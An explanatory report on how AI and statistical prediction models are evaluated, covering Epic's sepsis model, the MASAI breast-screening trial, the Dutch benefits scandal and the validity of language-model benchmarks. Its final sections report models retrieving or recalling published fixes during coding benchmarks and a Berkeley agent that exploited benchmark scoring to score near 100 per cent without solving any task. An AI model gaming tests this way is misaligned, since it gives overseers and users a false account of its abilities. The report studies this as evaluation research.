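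| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

The model classifies 87 per cent of stays correctly, but only 14.5 per cent of its alerts are correct. Most alerts are false, even though the false alarm rate is fairly low, because there are about thirty times as many stays without sepsis as with it. A system that never sent an alert would be right 96.7 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is not very informative here.

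If a model catches a share s of cases and flags a share f of non-cases, and a share b of patients have the condition (the base rate), then the share of its alerts that are true is sb/(sb + f(1 − b)). With s = 0.62, f = 0.124 and b = 0.033, 14.5 per cent of alerts are true. If one patient in five had sepsis, the same model would be right in 56 per cent of its alerts. When the condition is rarer, even a much better score can produce mostly false alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a five-input score that caught 76.4 per cent of cases in an emergency department and flagged 4.7 per cent of other patients. Only 5.8 per cent of its alerts were true, which implies that about four patients in a thousand had severe sepsis.

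Six false alarms for each true one may be acceptable if a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, but not if staff learn to ignore the alerts or if the response to an alert is itself harmful.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that repeatedly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

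Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the model on patients whose data had not been used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63. The model sent alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67 per cent). It caught the other 843, so 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. In most of those 843 stays, the patient received antibiotics promptly. The alerts could have made a difference in the remaining 183, about one in every 38 stays with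 an alert.

Epic disputed the conclusion. In a statement carried by TechTarget, a spokesperson said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The spokesperson also said the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients and had ignored the tuning needed before real use. The objection about the threshold is weak because Michigan's hospital committee had set it at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

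Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that definition even if its score rises just as the doctor acts, which is too late to help the doctor.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. In the three-input formula above, a patient with a temperature of 38.5 and a pulse of 110 has a 5 per cent probability of sepsis, which is below the threshold. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The value of a changes from 0 to 1, the probability rises to 29 per cent, and the computer alerts the doctor to the sepsis she has just started to treat. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input reveals the outcome the model is supposed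 to predict.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan, by discarding scores from progressively earlier points in each stay.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

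Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, though by less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

A model that can't predict better than doctors may still help them act faster. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. A contributor to AJMC describes what appears to be the same trial, says the alert was Epic's, and gives much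 of the credit to the people and procedures around it. The trial tested the score and the pharmacist's involvement together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had each trained it on their own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. The AUC fell only slightly, to between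 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Most of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The study did not examine whether the model saves lives.

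Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. In Boston, where the hospitals had not trained the second version on their own patients, its AUC was 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they assessed every prediction separately. In the per-prediction analysis, there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Their paper is a preprint from one hospital network, but the per-prediction analysis is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences.

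Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025. Performance can also change after installation. Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

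### Predicting how people's lives turn out

Predicting someone's future from facts about their life is harder than predicting sepsis from measurements of their body. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family faced eviction. The teams could use any method, and they had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

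The organisers used R² to score the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. Even the best entries predicted no outcome well, reaching about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the others. A regression with only four inputs did almost as well. Scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, partly because some events were much rarer than others. For example, 6 per cent of families faced eviction, while 21 per cent had a parent laid off.

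To find out why life outcomes are hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a study that has followed its participants for decades. They suggest that the sources of unpredictability may apply broadly. No algorithm can overcome some of them, because the data can't include events that happen after the last survey, such as a grandparent's death or the arrival of a good teacher.

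Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The essays may hold information that survey answers leave out. The results may not carry over to today's pupils, but they suggest that one disappointing contest doesn't set a limit on every kind of prediction.

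In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for cases where institutions use such predictions to make decisions about people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They compiled the 50 or so applications that Narayanan and Kapoor cite by reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents. Most of these applications use regression, but newer methods may not fix the problem, since the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had them and gained little.

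Better predictions would not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. The model's predictions would have been accurate on past records, but acting on them would have changed the conditions that made them accurate. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) therefore calls for a more "intervention-oriented" approach, which examines both how well a system predicts and what happens when an institution introduces it.

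Wang and colleagues conclude that any use of predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids a list of recurring flaws. That is a reasonable burden of proof when the decision is whether to jail someone. But a court that stops using a predictive formula still has to decide whom to release, and judges also rely on predictions to do that.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

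People were comparing the predictions of formulas and experts long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies of questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons. The formula was more accurate in 63, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65.

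Even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave an example from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings of the same students a few years later. Putting three facts about each applicant (test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of their college) on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Weights fitted to the data gave 0.38 when tested on new students, because the sample was small and the weights were partly fitted to noise.

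Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at picking out which facts matter but bad at combining them. An expert may weigh grades heavily in the morning and less after lunch, while a formula applies the same weights to every applicant. Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions far more often than they occur.

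These results are more consistent with the Fragile Families Challenge than they first appear. Squaring a correlation gives a rough equivalent of R², so Dawes's equal-weight formula scored about 0.23 and the admissions committee about 0.04. The formula was about as accurate as the Challenge's best predictions of children's grades. An R² of 0.2 is far from perfect prediction but much better than the committee's score. The decision to use a formula should depend on how well the people it would replace make the same prediction, and on whether anyone needs to make it at all. A college with limited places has to choose among applicants, but a benefit office doesn't have to investigate people just because it expects them to commit fraud.

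### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence for a narrow model comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

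Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29 per cent more than the 5.0 found without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round is due or, after a woman's last screening, within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Lund University describes this as 12 per cent fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference. The data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show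 that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly succeeded.

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups. A health service could adopt the system just to save radiologists' time. But the trial doesn't show whether fewer women die, and it tested only one program in one country. Newer software won't necessarily do better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave the top score to more of the cancers found by screening, 93.5 per cent against 87.1, but both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

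Breast cancer is rarer among screened women than sepsis is among hospital patients, so false alarms should be a worse problem in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of a trial in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and led to 22 recalls per 1,000 for further tests, so about 28 per cent of recalled women had cancer. The figure is that high because radiologists looked at every image before any woman was recalled. The software also had an easier task than a model that forecasts someone's future, because a tumour is often already visible on the mammogram. The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, including the radiologists, while most of the research on Epic's model compared its scores with records.

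### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An institution can also do serious harm through the way it uses a crude score. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they had no information about why an application had scored highly.

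The harm came from what the tax office did next. It could stop payments during an investigation, and for years it read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the government resigned the following month.

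Many parents came under suspicion because investigators targeted whole childcare agencies, which didn't require a score from the model. When the model did select a family, it could only rank applications, and all of its power came from the law and the officials who acted on the ranking. The demands for repayment would have been just as ruinous if the office had picked the same families by lottery. But using nationality as an input made things worse by concentrating the harm on people without Dutch citizenship.

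### The assumption that the system works

Public debate about the Dutch case has understandably focused on discrimination. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the survey of failures that Bender cites, argues that such debates often skip the earlier question of whether the system works at all.

They sort failures by cause. Some systems attempt a task that nobody can do, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have faults in their design or construction, break down when conditions change after deployment, or never had the abilities that the seller advertised. The leaking input in Epic's first model was a fault in design or construction, and its surge of alerts during the pandemic was a breakdown under changed conditions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints this classification and applies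 it to general-purpose models, which people may rely on too much if they misunderstand what the models can do.

Raji and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often AI products fail. MASAI is a good example of an AI product that works. But the paper's point about the order of the questions doesn't depend on the failure rate. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's second model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those explained by the groups' differing sepsis rates. Even so, 87 per cent of the encounters the model flagged at Michigan didn't involve sepsis.

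## What does a benchmark score show about a capability?

Researchers could judge Epic's model by whether it predicted sepsis. Language models have no single job, so developers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They treat a high score on a maths benchmark as evidence that a model can solve maths problems, including ones that aren't on the test. Whether the score supports that claim depends partly on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

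### Having a capability and showing it

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. His answer on one vase proves little, since he could guess. He could do badly on fifty vases because the room is dark, even if he has the ability. He could also get all fifty right without it, by remembering these particular vases from an earlier visit or by sorting them by wear in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

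The dark room illustrates the difference between competence, which is what Kevin is able to do, and performance, which is what he does on a given occasion. A language model's performance also depends on circumstances such as the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and how randomly the software picks each token. Testers can raise a score by adjusting these without changing the model's weights.

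Harding and Sharadin's definition allows for luck, bad conditions and accidental success. A model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has a will. Testers can check this explanation by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 to 24 + 34 and still answer 57 to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but gets 24 + 34 wrong.

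The definition also separates failures from refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 addition questions and gets 76 of the other 80 right, its benchmark score is 76 per cent, but it succeeded in 95 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin would count only the attempts, though they warn against relying on a narrow range of them. Five correct answers out of five would be weak evidence if the model had not attempted the other 95 questions.

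The words "some conditions" make a capability easier to establish than to rule out, which is why tests for dangerous skills need extensive elicitation. A hospital that will use one model with one set of instructions needs a narrower notion of capability, which Harding and Sharadin provide by allowing for abilities specific to a deployment. An auction house can safely employ Kevin if it handles only vases he has memorised, even though he couldn't judge a new one. Similarly, a perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from giving out bomb instructions, even though the underlying model could still write them.

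It isn't always clear whether an ability belongs to the model alone or to the model combined with the software around it. Harding and Sharadin normally count that software as part of the test conditions, but suggest treating very complex software as creating a new model. The distinction matters for puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where models did much better by writing a program than by listing the moves. A buyer whose system can't run programs shouldn't rely on the better result.

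On this account, a benchmark can't define a capability, because it tests the capability in only one way, and the right test depends on where people will use the model. Most things people want from models have no benchmark, and some, such as writing beautiful poetry or organising a particular person's calendar, probably never will.

### The bar exam as a chain of inferences

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Kane set out an argument-based approach to validity. In his account, people validate a particular interpretation of a test's scores rather than the test itself, so scores on the same exam may support a modest conclusion but not an ambitious one. To validate an interpretation, they write out every inference that leads from the score to the conclusion, identify the assumptions behind each inference, and test the most doubtful ones.

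GPT-4's reported result on the American bar exam shows how far apart those conclusions can be:

1. The model scored in the top tenth of candidates.
2. It knows the law that the exam covers.
3. It can do a lawyer's work.
4. It can do that work safely with no lawyer checking it.

A percentile on a law exam depends on who else took it. The same mark ranks higher among people retaking the exam after failing. To infer legal knowledge from the score, testers need results on new questions about the same law. In some questions, they should change a fact that affects the answer, such as the age of someone who signed a contract, and they should reword others without changing the answer. They also have to rule out that the exam questions were in the model's training data.

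Testing whether a model that knows the law can also practice it requires a sample of the work lawyers do, graded by lawyers who don't know whether a person or a model did it. Exam questions supply the facts, so they don't test whether a model can work out what to ask a client who may have left out an important one.

To judge whether a model can work safely without supervision, testers need evidence about its worst errors as well as its typical results. A model that drafts 99 excellent documents and gives the wrong filing deadline in the hundredth has a high average score, but the client may lose the case. Testers would need to know how often such errors happen in the office where the model will work, how much harm they do, and whether anyone would notice them in time.

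For human candidates, other evidence fills some of these gaps. Most American states require a law degree and a check of the candidate's character, and a lawyer who neglects clients can lose the licence to practise. Examiners also rely on the fact that someone who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can usually remember what a client said that morning. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that a language model with the first ability has the second, so we can infer less from a model's score than from the same score by a person.

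The first inference is the easiest to support, and it is enough for some purposes. A publisher that wants a model to draft practice questions for an editor to check needs little more from it than legal knowledge. But a tenant fighting an eviction with only the model's help needs every inference in the chain to hold.

### What audits of benchmarks found

Benchmark designers often leave out the argument that Kane asked for. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticised tests that researchers presented as measures of general ability. They examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, and argued that no finite collection of tasks can represent general ability. Because they argued from prominent examples, they didn't show how common the problem was.

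In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They selected these from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, using keywords, then a language model, and finally human judgement. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper.

The reviewers divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. A benchmark can go wrong if the task represents the phenomenon badly or the metric is a bad measure of performance on the task.

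About 78 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were for a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took all its questions from readily available datasets, which can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

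Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If one model gets 82 out of 100 questions right and another gets 78 right on a separate sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

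These percentages are approximate. Of the papers, 46 had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit also stops at 2024 and leaves out companies' private tests. A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its designers never explained why, so finding out whether it does requires looking at the scores.

### When tests of different abilities agree

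Psychologists check whether scores on tests of the same ability correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of a maths benchmark whose scores correlate as strongly with those of a geography quiz as with those of another maths benchmark. The models may well be solving mathematical problems, but the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

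Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped eight because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems had distorted the rankings. For each pair of remaining benchmarks, they compared the two rankings of the models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

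Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as tests of the same ability. Summarisation was the exception. Giving each model separate scores for reasoning and knowledge, instead of one score for both, hardly improved predictions of its answers to individual questions. It raised the AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models) by only 0.011.

Among the safety benchmarks, scores on tests with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all. One bias test, BBQ, asks questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Because it is often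 the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, better reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

In one analysis, a shared format (such as multiple choice, or written answers marked by another language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A model's score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore partly reflect how well it handles the test's format.

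The method can distinguish some concepts. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse correlation between models' scores on tests of refusing harmful requests and their scores on tests of not refusing harmless ones. But they left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their results don't cover agents. Weak agreement among safety tests may also reflect real differences in what they measure, since a model could be biased about gender but not about race. Ability tests may also agree strongly because some models are better at almost everything, which Desai and colleagues did not control for.

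### Inferring a hidden factor from scores

In a latent factor model, test scores are correlated because a few unobserved quantities, called factors, affect many tests. With a single factor, an AI system's score on a test is x = λf + e. Here f is the system's level on the factor, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. The error e covers everything specific to that test, such as confusing wording. If all the scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

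Suppose several hundred models take tests in law, history and maths, with these (invented) correlations:

| | Law | History | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| History | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Maths | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Multiplying the two correlations that involve law and dividing by the third gives the square of law's loading: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The loading for law is therefore 0.9, which makes the loadings for history and maths 0.8 and 0.7. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81 per cent for law but only 49 per cent for maths.

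Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this isn't yet evidence for a single factor. A fourth test provides a check. If coding correlates at 0.54 with law, its loading must be 0.6, so its correlations with history and maths should be 0.48 and 0.42. If the data match, one factor is enough. If the correlation between coding and maths is instead 0.75, those two tests share something that law and history lack, and the analyst adds a second factor. Real analyses fit dozens of loadings at once, but the reasoning is the same.

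The calculation doesn't show what the factor is. An analyst may call it "general ability", but the numbers would be the same if it were the amount of money spent on training.

### The general factor and model size

A strong general factor appears in large collections of models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Kearns reports that the main factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores. Other researchers have found three factors or eight. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that the number depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop adding factors.

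Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, which can make scores rise together even if the tests require different abilities. Height and vocabulary are similarly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

To test this, he used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task, including logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the agreement between tasks unexplained.

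Kearns then built the structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, these capabilities influence its scores, and each test has its own error. He also replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that runs from guessing to a perfect score. For questions with four options, this converts a score s to log((s − 0.25)/(1 − s)), apart from a change of scale. An improvement from 90 to 95 per cent then counts about 2.7 times as much as one from 50 to 55, because improvement is harder near the top.

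This version has no dominant factor. Its three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance. But when Kearns fitted the curve without model size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve, rather than the inclusion of model size, therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, so the result is weak evidence that the factor was model size. The structured model had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting scores on tasks left out of the fitting, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

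### Two tests of validity that disagree

Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that need tools, measure anything that other tests miss. He used release dates in place of model size, which most developers of leading commercial models don't publish. His data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. (One model can have several configurations if it can spend more or less effort on an answer.) Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

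In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, and they didn't. By the rule he had chosen, the data supported only one factor. When he extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share to 59.6 per cent, but with so few models the data were also consistent with no reduction.

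In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the economic scores. Using three factors instead explained 81 per cent and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance, so the average misses some useful information. He found the same when predicting the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks.

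The two tests can disagree because their standards differ. To count as a second factor, a pattern has to be stronger than random data of the same size would produce, which is hard with only 96 configurations. Much weaker patterns can improve a prediction. The predictive result holds for the linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and left the other three available, so the predictive test can't show whether the group as a whole adds anything new.

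### What a common factor can support

A strong common factor may be a real property of models that affects how well they do on many tasks. Or it may mean that the tests don't separate one ability from another, perhaps because they all depend on the same test-taking skills or because newer models are better at everything.

The average score on eleven tests predicts the score on a twelfth well, which supports the first reading. It wouldn't predict so well if the scores were mostly noise or reflected faults peculiar to each benchmark. A broad measure is also useful for some purposes, such as a regulator's first check on which models might have "high impact capabilities" under the EU AI Act.

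The second reading fits Desai and colleagues' finding that format can matter more than subject, and Zhu's finding that the main factor follows release dates. Both readings can be partly right. Models may differ in some real general ability, and a benchmark called "reasoning" may measure little else, which would make its score informative despite the misleading label.

Correlations between benchmark scores across existing models can't settle how separate two abilities are, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once. It would be more informative to give one copy of a model extra training in law and another copy extra training in maths, then test both copies in both subjects. If each copy improved only in its own subject, the two abilities would be at least partly separate.

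For a buyer, the part of a score that the general factor doesn't explain may matter most. Suppose a law firm is choosing between two models with the same overall average. If a test of contract work has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, that factor leaves 36 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a model's result will typically differ by 0.6 standard deviations from what its general level suggests. The firm would learn more by giving both models a sample of its own contracts and having its lawyers mark the results.

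## What makes test scores too high or too low?

A law firm that tests models on its own contracts is using a relevant test, but the scores can still be too high or too low. If the contracts and commentary on them are on a public website, a model may have learned the answers in training. If the firm's software cuts off long documents, a model may fail on contracts it could have handled. Both kinds of error affected SWE-bench Verified, which for about eighteen months was the standard test of whether AI systems could write software.

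SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the bug or added the feature. The model changes the code, and a program runs tests the model can't see. Some check that the change solves the problem, and others that the rest of the project still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes them all. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and threw out the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

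### Answers in the training data

The projects' code and the programmers' fixes are public. Next-token training makes a model more likely to produce text it was trained on, so a model trained on a fix may write the same fix when given the same bug. Researchers call this contamination.

To check whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 was given the fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't.

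A model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out, so recall alone doesn't prove that a score is too high. Better evidence comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's chain of thought included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. The best published score had risen six points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and remembering a few dozen fixes could produce a gain of that size.

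An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the leaderboard company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding similar copying.

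### Scoring that accepts too much

Scores can be too high when a faulty answer key gives credit for a wrong answer or weak software tests pass an unfinished program. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after checking its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the engineers who reviewed the tasks named "low-coverage tests" as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of them. These tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

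Some benchmarks give high scores to systems that don't do the tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight prominent agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100 per cent on five and roughly 100 per cent on a sixth, without solving a single task. It also scored about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld. A high score on these benchmarks therefore isn't enough to rule out cheating, though the experiment doesn't show that any published score came from it.

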